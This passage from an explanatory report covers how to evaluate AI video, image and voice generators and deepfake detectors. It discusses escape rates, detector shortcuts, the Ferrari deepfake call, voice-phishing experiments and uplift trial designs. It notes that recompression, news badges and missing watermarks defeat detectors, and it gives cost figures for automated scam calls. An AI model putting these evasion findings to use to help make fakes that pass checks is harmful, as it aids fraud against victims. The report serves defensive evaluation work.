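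Software can make this error even more often than people. One of the nine detectors that Fu and colleagues tested classified only 17.5% of a set of electronic documents correctly. Half of the documents were genuine, and Nano Banana 2 had edited the other half. Even if all the detector's correct answers were for genuine documents, it would have recognised only 35% of them, so it must have called at least 65% of the genuine documents fake.

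These figures come from people and software whose task was to find fakes. In a dispute, doubt often begins when the other side alleges that a recording is AI-generated. To measure the effect, testers can show the same genuine evidence to two groups and tell only one of them that the opponent calls it a fake. If acceptance falls from 90% to 80%, about 200 people in each group is usually enough to detect the change. Two more groups should judge generated evidence with and without the allegation. The allegation may be useful if it reduces belief in fakes much more than in genuine items, but if it reduces both equally, it only helps whoever wants to discredit the evidence.

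A variation would measure how much a particular generator makes people reject genuine evidence. Before judging the evidence, one group would see examples of the generator's output and another would see ordinary photographs. Any extra rejection in the first group would be a harm the generator can cause even when nobody has submitted a fake. The earlier finding that people became more doubtful of human-made videos after watching labelled AI videos suggests this effect is plausible.

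Testers should record how long each genuine claimant waited and what extra proof they had to provide, as well as whether the claim succeeded, because the final decision may not reflect all the harm. For example, an insurer may eventually pay every honest customer but make a third of them wait a month while it looks for the original files.

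## Using detection software as a measuring instrument

Insurers and newspapers use detection software to catch fakes. Evaluators can also use it to compare generators, by running each generator's output through the same detectors and counting how many fakes they miss. This is much cheaper than paying a panel of viewers, and anyone with the same software and files can repeat it. But detectors and people respond to different things, so the generator that escapes detection most often may not be the one that deceives people most often.

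### Turning detector scores into an escape rate

Most detectors give each item a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that seem more likely to be AI-generated. The AUC is the chance that a random generated item scores higher than a random real one. Suppose three real photographs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three generated ones score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each generated photograph with each real one gives nine pairs. The generated one scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

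The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every generated item scored 0.02 and every real one 0.01, the AUC would be 1, but a user who flagged everything above 0.5 would miss every generated item. A second measure, the *escape rate*, uses a threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of the real items, such as 5%. The escape rate is the share of generated items that score below it. A detector that guessed at random would flag 5% of everything, so its escape rate would be 95%.

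*GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025), a test plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same scores for detectors and generators. An AUC near 1 means a good detector and a poor generator, and an AUC of 0.5 or less means the reverse. The plan allows false alarms on 10% of real images. With a more lenient limit, fewer generated images escape detection, so escape rates are comparable only at the same false alarm rate.

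To rank generators, a tester keeps the detectors and the real items fixed and changes only the generator. The tester gives every generator the same requests and compresses all files, real and generated, the same way. The tester then sets each detector's threshold using only the real items and reports an escape rate for every combination of generator and detector, because an average across detectors can hide that some of them don't work.

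### Nine video generators and 19 detectors

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RA-Bench, a test set built from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. The researchers gave nine video generators the first frame and a written description of each clip, and the generators produced 16,056 clips. Safety filters on the five commercial generators blocked about 5% of the requests, so those generators' results may leave out some of the most sensitive scenes.

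Of the 19 detectors, seven were conventional, ten were general-purpose AI models that accept video or images, and two were such models with extra training in detection. Twenty people also judged the clips without knowing where each came from. The table compares the average results for the conventional detectors, the results for a version of Skyra (one of the specially trained models), and the fooling rate among the human reviewers.

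| Generator | AUC, seven detectors | Escape rate, seven detectors | Escape rate, Skyra | Fooling rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.475 | 96.0% | 40% | 52% |
| Kling | 0.488 | 96.5% | 27% | 48% |
| HappyHorse | 0.491 | 93.6% | 27% | 37% |
| Runway | 0.439 | 97.2% | 27% | 35% |
| Hailuo | 0.540 | 94.8% | 78% | 32% |
| LTX | 0.573 | 94.0% | 38% | 30% |
| Wan2.2 Lightning | 0.542 | 92.9% | 68% | 29% |
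| Wan2.2 | 0.509 | 93.7% | 66% | 27% |
| OmniWeaving | 0.561 | 92.5% | 84% | 20% |

The seven detectors' escape rates are measured at a 5% false alarm rate, where guessing would miss 95% of generated clips. Every generator's escape rate is within three points of that, so on average these detectors could hardly distinguish the clips from real footage. The same detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier test sets. NPR caught 81% of GPT-Image-2's text-heavy pictures in the study by Wang and colleagues, but between 3% and 6% of each generator's clips here.

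Testers can rank generators by how often a detector misses their fakes only if the detector works reasonably well. Of the seven detectors, ForgeLens came closest to this, catching 25% of the clips from Wan2.2 Lightning and 3% of those from Seedance 2.0. Before using a detector, testers should check that the share of fakes it catches is far higher than its false alarm rate for at least one generator.

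A detector with an AUC well below 0.5 can separate real clips from generated ones, but it labels them the wrong way round. When Liang and colleagues had Wan2.2 make clips from text alone, without a real first frame, the average AUC fell from 0.51 to 0.33, which made the text-only clips the better fakes by NIST's rule. But one detector, CNNSpot, had an AUC of 0.16 on them, and reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.84. The text-only clips therefore contained more evidence of their origin, and a software update could make them easy to catch.

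The general-purpose models had a different problem, which was that their results depended on the form of the answer. GPT-5.5's numerical ratings had an AUC of 0.62, but its verdicts labelled fewer than 5% of the generated clips as fake. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, detected 20% of the fakes when asked for a simple verdict and 98% of the same clips when asked for a diagnosis first. Testers also need to keep the wording of the question fixed, because it can change the result this much.

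### What the software responds to

Liang and colleagues found that clip length caused much of the wide variation in escape rates that makes Skyra look like the best instrument in the table. When they had Wan2.2 make the same scenes again with every clip fixed at about five seconds, Skyra's catch rate rose from 34% to 96%.

The detector Skyra receives 16 frames from each clip, each marked with its time. On average, it caught clips that ended at exactly five seconds 49 percentage points more often than other clips. When researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the gap fell to 1.5 points. In Skyra's published training data, an ending at exactly five seconds tended to go with one of the two labels, real or fake, so the model had probably learned to rely on it. A generator that produced five-second clips would have looked easy to detect however convincing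 its pictures were.

Asking a detector for its reasons might expose such shortcuts, if the reasons are true. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 16 types of deepfake across images, video and audio. It scores multimodal models on whether they identify the faults that human annotators marked, whether their verdict is right, and whether their explanation describes faults that don't exist. Models needed to perceive the real faults to detect fakes reliably, but invented faults could seriously disrupt their decisions.

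An evaluator could use the same annotations to sort the clips a detector correctly flags by whether people can see the fault it reports. If the detector flags a clip because a hand has six fingers, and annotators confirm it, a viewer could notice the fault too. Detection based on a fault that nobody can find gives little evidence of how well the clip would deceive an audience.

### Whether people and software miss the same fakes

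In the RA-Bench results, two rankings of the nine generators, one by average escape rate across the seven detectors and one by human fooling rate, have a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. That is encouraging for such weak detectors, but with only nine generators the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to above 0.9.

For Skyra, the correlation is −0.65. An evaluator who relied on Skyra alone would have called OmniWeaving the most dangerous of the nine generators because it escaped detection by Skyra most often, yet it fooled people least often. When frame numbers replace times, the correlation weakens to about −0.17, so Skyra's ranking is almost unrelated to the human one.

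People and software can also be compared clip by clip. Five reviewers in turn called the same 633 generated clips real. Chance would have produced roughly 150 such clips if their answers had depended only on which generator made a clip, so some clips convince nearly everyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, identified 34% of the 633 as generated, compared with 50% of a sample with the same mix of generators, so it tended to miss the clips that people missed. The conventional detectors' average AUC fell only from 0.495 to 0.475, but it was already close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

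A similar pattern exists for still images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that leading detectors' accuracy falls towards chance on Chameleon, a set of AI images that had deceived people, taken from online communities.

Software can also catch fakes that fool experts. In a press release from May 2026, the detection company AI or Not reports that its product caught every fake X-ray in a set made with GPT-4o and was 95% accurate overall. If half the X-rays were real, the product mislabelled about 10% of the real ones as fake. Tordjman's radiologists averaged 75% on their mix of real and generated X-rays. But in the study by Tan and colleagues, AI models caught far fewer of the pictures generated by Gemini 3 Pro Image than members of the public did.

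A generator's ability to escape detectors is therefore weak evidence that it deceives people. The inference is more reasonable when several detectors that work in different ways agree, and when their ranking of generators has matched the ranking from a human test on at least some of the same generators.

### Compression and circulating fakes

Social media platforms shrink and recompress videos, which can erase the traces a detector uses without changing anything a viewer would notice. To simulate this, Liang and colleagues took clips matched to 150 of the real events, recompressed them, halved their width and height, lowered their frame rate and added a news-style badge. The specially trained models' average catch rate fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The ranking of the conventional detectors also changed, with ForgeLens's AUC falling from 0.62 to 0.36 while DeCoF's rose from 0.60 to 0.62.

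Adding just the badge to recompressed clips cut the specially trained models' catch rate from 30% to 14%. People might make the same mistake, since a news logo can make footage look trustworthy. The loss of fine detail, by contrast, can hide a fake from software while making it look worse to a viewer. Testers should measure escape rates on the original files and on files that have gone through the channel the claim is about.

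*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that people had shared in 2024. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites in 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A video detector that had scored 0.96 would drop to 0.48, which is about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

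Commercial detectors and models the researchers trained on the new material did better, but still worse than forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* notes that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

Circulating fakes are a good test of detectors but a poor way to rank generators, because often nobody knows which generator made a clip, how many attempts it took or how it was edited afterwards. Some of the items also came from users of a detection platform, who had presumably found them suspicious, so the collection may under-represent fakes that nobody doubted.

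### Watermarks

A watermark can make a convincing video easy to flag. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three leading chatbots about videos from OpenAI's Sora. When the videos lacked Sora's watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as generated in 78% to 95% of prompts. A tester who used only watermarked files would have concluded that Sora's videos were easy for software to detect, when the chatbots were mostly detecting the watermark.

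Invisible marks such as Google's SynthID can give equally capable generators very different escape rates. Suppose two generators make equally realistic pictures, but only one adds a mark that the detector can read. Its escape rate might be 2% and the other's 80%. The lower rate is a real benefit to anyone who checks for the mark, but it doesn't mean that the generator makes less realistic pictures.

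Developers can separate the two effects by testing output before the product adds its marks. Outside testers without access to such output should report which marks the files carried and which detectors could read them. They should also exclude detectors that rely on marks from any ranking of realism.

### Commercial tools that reject real pictures

An escape rate means little if the detector also rejects real pictures. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial tools for NewsGuard on 15 authentic photographs related to the war in Iran. They also used AI to make two edited versions of each photograph. One had improved lighting and a blurred background, and the other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to be sinking. They counted a picture as "fake" if a tool gave it a 50% or higher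 chance of being AI-generated.

| Tool | Real photographs called fake | Light edits called fake | Misleading edits called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |

The audit gives two conflicting figures for Hive's result on misleading edits: nine pictures and 73.33%, which would be 11 pictures. Across all the tools, 13% of verdicts on real photographs wrongly called them fake. But with only 15 real photographs, even a tool with no false alarms in the test is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 22%.

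Sightengine missed 67% of the 15 misleading edits, while AI or Not caught them all. Some of that difference comes from what each company wants its tool to catch. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that its tool flags any trace of AI editing, whereas Sightengine's founder said its basic model is for fully generated or heavily edited images. At least one tool disagreed with the others in 35 of the 45 cases. An evaluator should choose tools whose definition of "fake" matches the claim, and set their thresholds using a few hundred real items instead of accepting the 50% default.

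False alarms also cause harm directly. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a genuine video of himself in a café to disprove rumours of his death, social media users shared a Hive result as proof that he was dead. It put the chance of AI generation at 96.9%. Slight editing that blurred the background had apparently caused the error.

### Official testing programmes

NIST's GenAI programme tests generators and detectors against each other. Generator teams submit material, detector teams run their software on it and submit the scores, and NIST uses those scores to evaluate every pairing. NIST originally reasoned that finding the best generators requires the most capable human judges and detectors, and that the best detectors are those most accurate on the best generators (quoted in THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program*, 2024). This would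 be circular with software alone, because each side's score depends on the quality of the other, but human judges provide an independent check.

The published results cover only text. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 entries from generator teams and 348 from detector teams, in a task that involved summarising articles. In the first round, one detector entry had an AUC of 0.37 on summaries from GPT-4, while another had an AUC of 1.000. Some generators beat most detectors, but some detectors identified the output of almost every generator. Detectors generally improved over three rounds, although the test material changed between rounds.

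NIST also calculates a Brier score for the generated items, which is the average of (score − 1)². It is 0 if the detector gives every generated item a score of 1 (certainly fake) and 1 if it gives every one a score of 0 (certainly real). In the pilot, GPT-3.5's summaries got a "perfect" 1 against one detector entry. But that entry gave almost everything a 0, including the summaries people wrote, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-3.5's summaries were convincing.

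NIST published its test plan for images in March 2025, but in October 2026 it still listed its 2026 image and audio challenges as "coming soon". Its challenges on text and image watermarks had begun.

The British programme concentrates on detectors. In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a framework for testing detection tools on problems such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The Home Office had already combined benchmark tests with a live event in January, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. More than 350 participants had to identify real, fake and partly altered media under time pressure. The government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published two weeks after the announcement, describes results that will set industry standards "once complete" but contains no scores.

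The government seems to have limited confidence in detection. In *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, Mortimer (2026) reported on 1 December that ministers had rejected the ban and said there was no failsafe way to tell when AI had made something.

The US Department of Homeland Security is adding deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents to its tests of remote identity checks, according to Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026). If the department also reported results for each generator, the tests would show which generators get past identity checks most often.

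### Comparisons over time

Detectors are most useful for repeated comparisons, because software always gives the same answer for the same file. Random variation in generation also has little effect on the results. When Liang and colleagues remade the clips from four open generators twice, with different random starting points, each generator's average AUC changed by no more than about 0.01. A human panel would need thousands of judgements to be that consistent.

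To follow generators over several years, a tester can store exact copies of the detectors, the real items and the requests, and test every new generator with them. Online detection services may change without notice, so the stored detectors should run on the tester's own computers. A few old generators should stay in the test as a reference, because a change in their escape rates would mean that something in the procedure has changed.

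A rising escape rate may still mean that the new generator is more realistic, or only that it leaves traces the old detectors weren't trained to recognise. A small human test on the same clips can help show which. Suppose a new generator's escape rate is 90%, up from 60% for the previous version, but people call 40% of each version's clips real. Then the detectors probably need replacing, and the tester has little reason to tell the public that the new version is more deceptive.

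When testers replace detectors, they should run both the old and new sets on the same generators at least once, so readers can see how much of any jump in results comes from the new software. They should also keep some detectors private, since developers may train their generators against public ones. Liang and colleagues suggest doing this to make videos more realistic.

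## Testing whether the media changes what people do

A detector can recognise a fake voice perfectly and still fail to prevent fraud if its warning appears after an employee has sent the money. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) therefore argue in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that tests of deepfakes used in calls and targeted messages should measure whether the recipient does what the impersonator wants.

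They describe two gaps between a detector's benchmark score and a claim that it prevents deception. The first is external validity, since the score may not carry over to real channels. Many detectors look for odd textures, flicker between frames or unnatural blinking. Newer generators leave fewer of these traces, and compression can hide them, as the tests by Liang and colleagues showed.

The second gap, consequential validity, would remain even if the detector worked equally well everywhere. A correct warning can come too late, or the recipient may ignore it or have no way to check who is calling.

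### The Ferrari call

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases its account on unnamed people familiar with the incident. The number and profile picture were unfamiliar. In a live call that followed, the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and said the deal required a currency transaction. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

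The voice would probably have scored well on a test of identity match, but the attack failed because the caller didn't know the title of a book. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* recommends the same kind of check, such as asking what kind of dog the person has. After staged scam calls with cloned voices, participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* proposed that families agree on codewords.

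A single case can't show what made the difference. The executive might have asked the same question if the voice had been flawless, because the number was wrong and the request was strange. Measuring the voice's contribution would take an experiment that changes only the voice.

### Scenarios and four measures

Ho and colleagues replace the single clip with a scenario, which has five parts:

s = (channel, roles, requested action, decision point, termination condition)

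At Ferrari, the channel was a phone call, the roles were chief executive and subordinate, and the requested action was the currency transaction. The *decision point* is when the recipient can complete that action. The *termination condition* is the event that ends the test, such as the caller hanging up. These two timing details are the main addition to the six-part claim described earlier.

They propose four measures:

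- The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks in which the recipient doesn't complete the harmful action.
- The benign pass-through rate is the share of honest interactions that proceed without unnecessary interruption.
- Precision is the share of interruptions that concern a real attack, at a stated base rate (the share of interactions that are attacks).
- Intervention latency is how long the defence takes to act. The tester compares it with the decision point by calculating a margin, m = time of decision − time of intervention. A warning 20 seconds after the payment has a margin of −20 seconds.

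The honest interactions should resemble the attacks, because real executives also make urgent and confidential requests. Otherwise a defence could score well by interrupting anyone who sounds rushed.

Many attacks fail without any defence, so the prevention rate needs a control group. If 70% of employees ignore a fraudulent request without a warning system and 85% ignore it with one, the system has raised the rate by 15 percentage points. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which develops a scam detection system, three groups watched the same simulated call from a fake prosecutor. Two received AI warnings, and the third served as the control.

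Ho and colleagues also suggest comparing defences that analyse the media, the conversation or both. Analysing the conversation means checking whether the caller has the authority they claim, whether the request fits normal procedure, and whether the caller uses pressure to discourage checks. In a 2026 case in Japan, a job applicant suspected of being a deepfake withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person, before anyone had analysed the recording.

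The framework is conceptual and has no data yet. Ho and colleagues haven't shown that people can label suspicious conversations consistently, or that analysing conversations prevents more attacks than analysing the media alone.

### Why most warnings can be false

In one of their hypothetical examples, a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of honest interactions pass. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 interactions contain 100 attacks and 99,900 honest interactions. The defence stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 honest people:

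precision = 90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

That is about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. The table shows how precision changes with the base rate and the pass-through rate.

| Attacks per 100,000 interactions | Honest interactions passed | Attacks stopped | Honest interactions interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
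| 100 | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 10 | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The detector's AUC would be the same in the first, second and fourth rows, so a buyer couldn't see the difference from AUC alone. Base rates are rarely known exactly, and Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

Whether 8.3% is acceptable depends on how much trouble an interruption causes. A company may be willing to make eleven unnecessary calls to prevent one large fraudulent transfer, but few people would keep a phone service that blocked eleven honest callers for every scammer.

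Checking only high-value decisions can improve precision. Suppose payments to new accounts make up 2,000 of the 100,000 interactions but include 80 of the 100 attacks. Using the same defence only on those payments would stop 72 attacks and interrupt about 19 honest ones, for a precision of 79%. However, it would no longer stop any of the other 20 attacks.

### From scoring defences to scoring generators

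These measures score a defence. A tester can score a generator by changing only how the request arrives and keeping the people, the request and the company's checks the same. The tester randomly assigns each participant to receive the request as text, from a human mimic or through generated media, then compares how many comply. Without random assignment, the group that received generated media might happen to contain more trusting people.

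Suppose each group has 100 people, and 12 comply with the text and 27 with the cloned voice. The uplift over text is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.27 × 0.73/100) = 0.055

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 26 points. The cloned voice very probably helped, but the benefit could be small or very large. Reliably detecting a smaller increase, from 12% to 17%, would take about 770 people in each group.

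If 24 people comply with the human mimic, the clone's lead over the mimic is only 3 points, with an interval from about −9 to 15. Comparing the clone with the written request estimates what a familiar voice adds, while comparing it with the mimic estimates what the generator adds for someone who could already find a good mimic. Most criminals can't find one, and a mimic can make only one call at a time, so a generator that only matches a mimic could still lead to more fraud.

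A fourth group could hear the real executive make the request. If only 30% of them comply, a clone that gets 27% to comply is already almost as effective as a perfect copy could be.

The text should also allow as much conversation as the voice. Comparing a live call with an email would mix the effect of the voice with the effect of being able to answer objections. A voicemail is a fair match for an email, and a live call is a fair match for a live text chat. Testers should ask about realism only after the participant has decided what to do.

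### Voice phishing experiments

Voice phishing is fraud by phone or voice message. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) came close to the uplift design with a survey of 4,100 American adults. Each participant got a recording or transcript of one call. The 37 conditions covered five scams, six AI voice systems and human callers for comparison. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the AI callers' scam requests.

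The highest compliance rate was 36.1%, for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. The odds of compliance (the share who comply divided by the share who don't) were 5.33 times those for a fake call from Mastercard, which implies that roughly 10% complied with the Mastercard call. This difference doesn't measure the effect of cloning, because the story changed along with the voice. A human stranger asking for a donation achieved nearly the same rate as the cloned sister, 32.6%. The participants were presumably not hearing their own sisters, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of a familiar voice.

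*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study, reports that the best AI voices matched human callers in many comparisons. It doesn't give separate compliance rates for recordings and transcripts, so readers can't tell how much hearing the request, rather than reading it, increased compliance.

Recognising an AI voice seems to have offered little protection. Participants identified AI callers as AI 70.3% of the time but recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, so they tended to suspect callers of being AI whether or not they were. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they thought the caller was AI. This is only a correlation, and people already inclined to help may have rated the caller as more persuasive for that reason.

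Heiding and colleagues think the main danger is the low cost of the calls. They estimate that using a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the profitable AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would cost about $16,120, which would take 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to recover. These profits are small and depend partly on what people said in a survey they would do. But the estimate suggests that measuring uplift per call can understate the danger, since a generator that is no more persuasive than a person can still make many more calls profitable.

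*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) measured what people did when they didn't know they were in a study. In March 2017, the researchers phoned 3,000 staff at an American university with recorded messages asking for the last four digits of their Social Security number. They counted anyone who entered digits and didn't later say they had been unconvinced as possibly tricked.

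A synthetic voice possibly tricked 2 of 300 people, and a human voice reading the same message possibly tricked 6 of 300. The difference wasn't statistically significant (95% interval for human minus synthetic: about −0.5 to 3.2 percentage points). With so few people tricked, the human voice could have made no difference or made the call several times as effective. Synthetic voices have also improved greatly since 2017.

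The story had a much clearer effect. Calls supposedly from the tax office possibly tricked 3 of 600 people, compared with 39 of 600 for calls supposedly from the employer. The employer calls also came from a local number, which may have helped. But a tax call from a local number possibly tricked only 6 of 300 people, compared with 21 of 300 for a matching call about withheld pay.

People have complied with AI callers at far higher rates in role-play. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), 240 people played a secretary at a fictional company and answered three calls from an AI voice. In one call, the AI tried to obtain confidential information, and 124 people (52%) gave it.

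Warnings made a large difference. In the group told only to behave professionally, 46 of 60 people disclosed the information, compared with 20 of 60 in the group told that scammers had already targeted the company by phone. The researchers recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, but the 43-percentage-point gap is too large to be chance. Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the information, 48 deflected the request, for example by suggesting an email or a colleague who could help.

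The 52% doesn't measure uplift, because nobody received the same request from a human caller or in a text chat. If a human caller had obtained the information from 60% of people, the AI voice would have been less effective than the human. Adding a human-caller group and a text-chat group would make the study a test of the voice system.

*Hello, It's Me* (2021) shows that a listening test can be a poor guide to whether people will comply with a synthetic voice. When people in an online survey compared an unfamiliar speaker's real voice with a synthetic copy, half said they were hearing two different people, and only 17% said the voices were the same. The researchers then used the same speech system in staged video interviews with 14 computer science students. The cameras were off, and one of the two interviewers spoke only through synthetic recordings. All 14 students answered that interviewer's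 question, opened a website when asked and gave their student number.

Only four students said afterwards that the voice had seemed odd. Several said they had trusted it because a real interviewer was present or because the invitation had come through their department. A real second interviewer would probably have got the same answers from all 14, so the uplift was most likely zero or negative. The result is still worrying because even a poor copy of a voice was enough to get those answers.

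An uplift experiment needs the same script in every group. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a detection test in which human speakers and AI voices read four scam scripts and 22 listeners judged which clips were AI. Accuracy was only 37.5%. The paper reports a d′ near zero, but accuracy that far below 50% suggests that listeners heard a difference and misjudged which voices were AI. The test used only two human and two AI speakers, so the result may be peculiar to those voices. Bhatti and colleagues could have added a small uplift experiment with almost no extra work by first asking listeners whether they would do what the caller wanted, and then whether the caller was human.

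### Deepfake video, belief and memory

Research on video has mostly measured what people believe, feel or remember. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as video than in other forms. This is direct evidence that video has an advantage, but three stories are a small sample, and people who find a story credible may not act on it.

Evidence on memory is less alarming. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports on a study led by misinformation researcher Gillian Murphy, who didn't think the findings showed a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with existing methods of misinformation. A deepfake can therefore create a false memory even if a written lie would have worked just as well.

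Even people who know that a video is fake can be influenced by it. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or moral failings. In the first two experiments, the video showed a fictional local politician talking over a glass of wine in a bar, as if filmed in a private conversation. Despite warnings that the video was fake, many participants relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted that it was fake.

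The warning was right about the video's origin but didn't fully remove the video's influence on viewers. This is a failure of consequential validity, one of the two gaps Ho and colleagues describe.

A tester could find out whether video caused the lasting influence by showing one group the fake video and another group a written version of the same confession, both with the same warning. A third group would see no confession. If the first two groups rated the politician equally guilty, and guiltier than the third group did, the cause would be the accusation itself, and a better video generator might make little difference.

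In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe that deepfakes of politicians were real, but didn't undo the damage to viewers' attitudes toward those politicians. Most of that damage had faded by the end of the week. Testers should therefore measure attitudes as well as belief, and repeat both measurements later to see how long the effects last, because short-lived damage matters more just before an election than at other times.

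None of these video studies measured an action such as voting, donating or sending money. Judging whether someone is guilty is closer to action than judging whether a video is authentic, but a viewer may think worse of a politician and still vote for them.

### How realistic a trial can be

Participants who know they are in a study may behave differently than they otherwise would. In a role-play, they lose nothing by disclosing a fictional password, and they may want to be helpful. They may also be more alert than on a busy afternoon at work.

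Comparing groups removes part of this problem. If the artificial setting raises compliance by 10 points in every group, the uplift stays the same. If it halves compliance, the 12% and 27% in the earlier example become 6% and 13.5%. The uplift falls from 15 points to 7.5, but the clone is still 2.25 times as effective as the text. Testers should therefore report both the uplift and the ratio of the two rates. Neither is reliable if people guess that the study is about AI voices, because they may then become suspicious only of the voice.

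Ho and colleagues suggest hiding simulated attacks among routine interactions and reporting what participants knew. Hiding the attacks makes the test more realistic, but it requires deceiving participants. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited only people who had opted in to studies that use deception, gave them fictional information to protect, and explained the study's purpose afterwards. People who sign up for such studies may be more suspicious than the general public.

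Tu and colleagues went further and, with the approval of the university's ethics board, didn't ask for consent at all. They prepared the university's IT security staff for reports, recorded only whether someone pressed a digit, and played an explanation immediately afterwards. Even so, the human resources department refused to let them use its name. The journalism school warned its staff by email within five hours, and the telephone office blocked some of the calls. Complaints then stopped the experiment for about 12 hours, until the ethics board decided the benefits outweighed the harm.

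A trial with a cloned voice would be more intrusive, because it would also exploit employees' trust in a particular colleague. The employer's agreement gives testers access to realistic channels and somebody to call if things go wrong, but it can't replace the employees' consent. A reasonable compromise is to ask staff weeks in advance to agree to an unspecified security exercise, as in the voicemail experiment described earlier. Before the trial starts, the testers should secure the right to publish the results, as they should when working with a developer.

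People who comply in a trial also might not lose money in a real scam. Heiding and colleagues included people who were unsure in their count. Some of the university staff who entered digits told Tu and colleagues that the digits were false. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) counted how many of its 101 participants clicked a link in a phishing email. A click is a real action, unlike an answer in a survey, but a person who clicks may close the page without typing anything.

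Testers can reduce this gap by placing the decision point as close to the loss as ethics allows. In a payment exercise, the employee can complete the whole process in a system that moves no money, while the usual second person approves or rejects the payment. If that person stops 80% of fraudulent payments in both groups, compliance falls from 27% to 5.4% with the cloned voice and from 12% to 2.4% with the text, and the uplift shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3. But the second person may stop fewer payments if they also hear the cloned voice, so the trial should include that person instead of assuming a fixed rate.

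## Turning the results into a judgement of risk

A full set of tests produces several numbers, which can indicate different levels of risk. An invented example shows how to use them to decide whether to release the generator, restrict it or strengthen the checks that protect people from it.

A developer plans to release a video generator that makes 15-second clips in which a real person appears to speak in their own voice. The developer worries most about payment fraud, so it runs a trial in which 800 accounts staff get a payment request in a fake video message from their executive and another 800 get one in an email. Before the trial, the developer decides that the video must raise compliance by at least 10 percentage points to count as clearly better than the email. It also tests whether insurers pay claims supported by fake dashcam footage.

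### One generator's results

| Test | Estimate (95% interval) | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers pick the real clip from a pair | 58% correct (55–61%) | Attentive people can tell the clips from real ones, but not well | The clips are indistinguishable from real footage |
| Colleagues say who is speaking | 70% name the executive (60–78%) | The likeness usually works on people who know the person | Colleagues would do what the speaker asks |
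| Face recognition that accepts one stranger in 200 | 48% of clips accepted (41–55%) | The clips pass this system about half the time | The clips would pass other systems or a live check |
| Claims handlers get a full claim with dashcam footage | 22% of false claims paid (15–31%) | Normal checks stop most false claims | Insurers that check less are equally safe |
| Detectors, at a 5% false alarm rate | 94% of clips escape (92–96%) | Platforms can't rely on these detectors | People believe the clips |
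| Accounts staff start a payment | 16% after the video, 12% after the email: 4 points more (1–7) | The video helps the fraud a little | The video is clearly better than an email |

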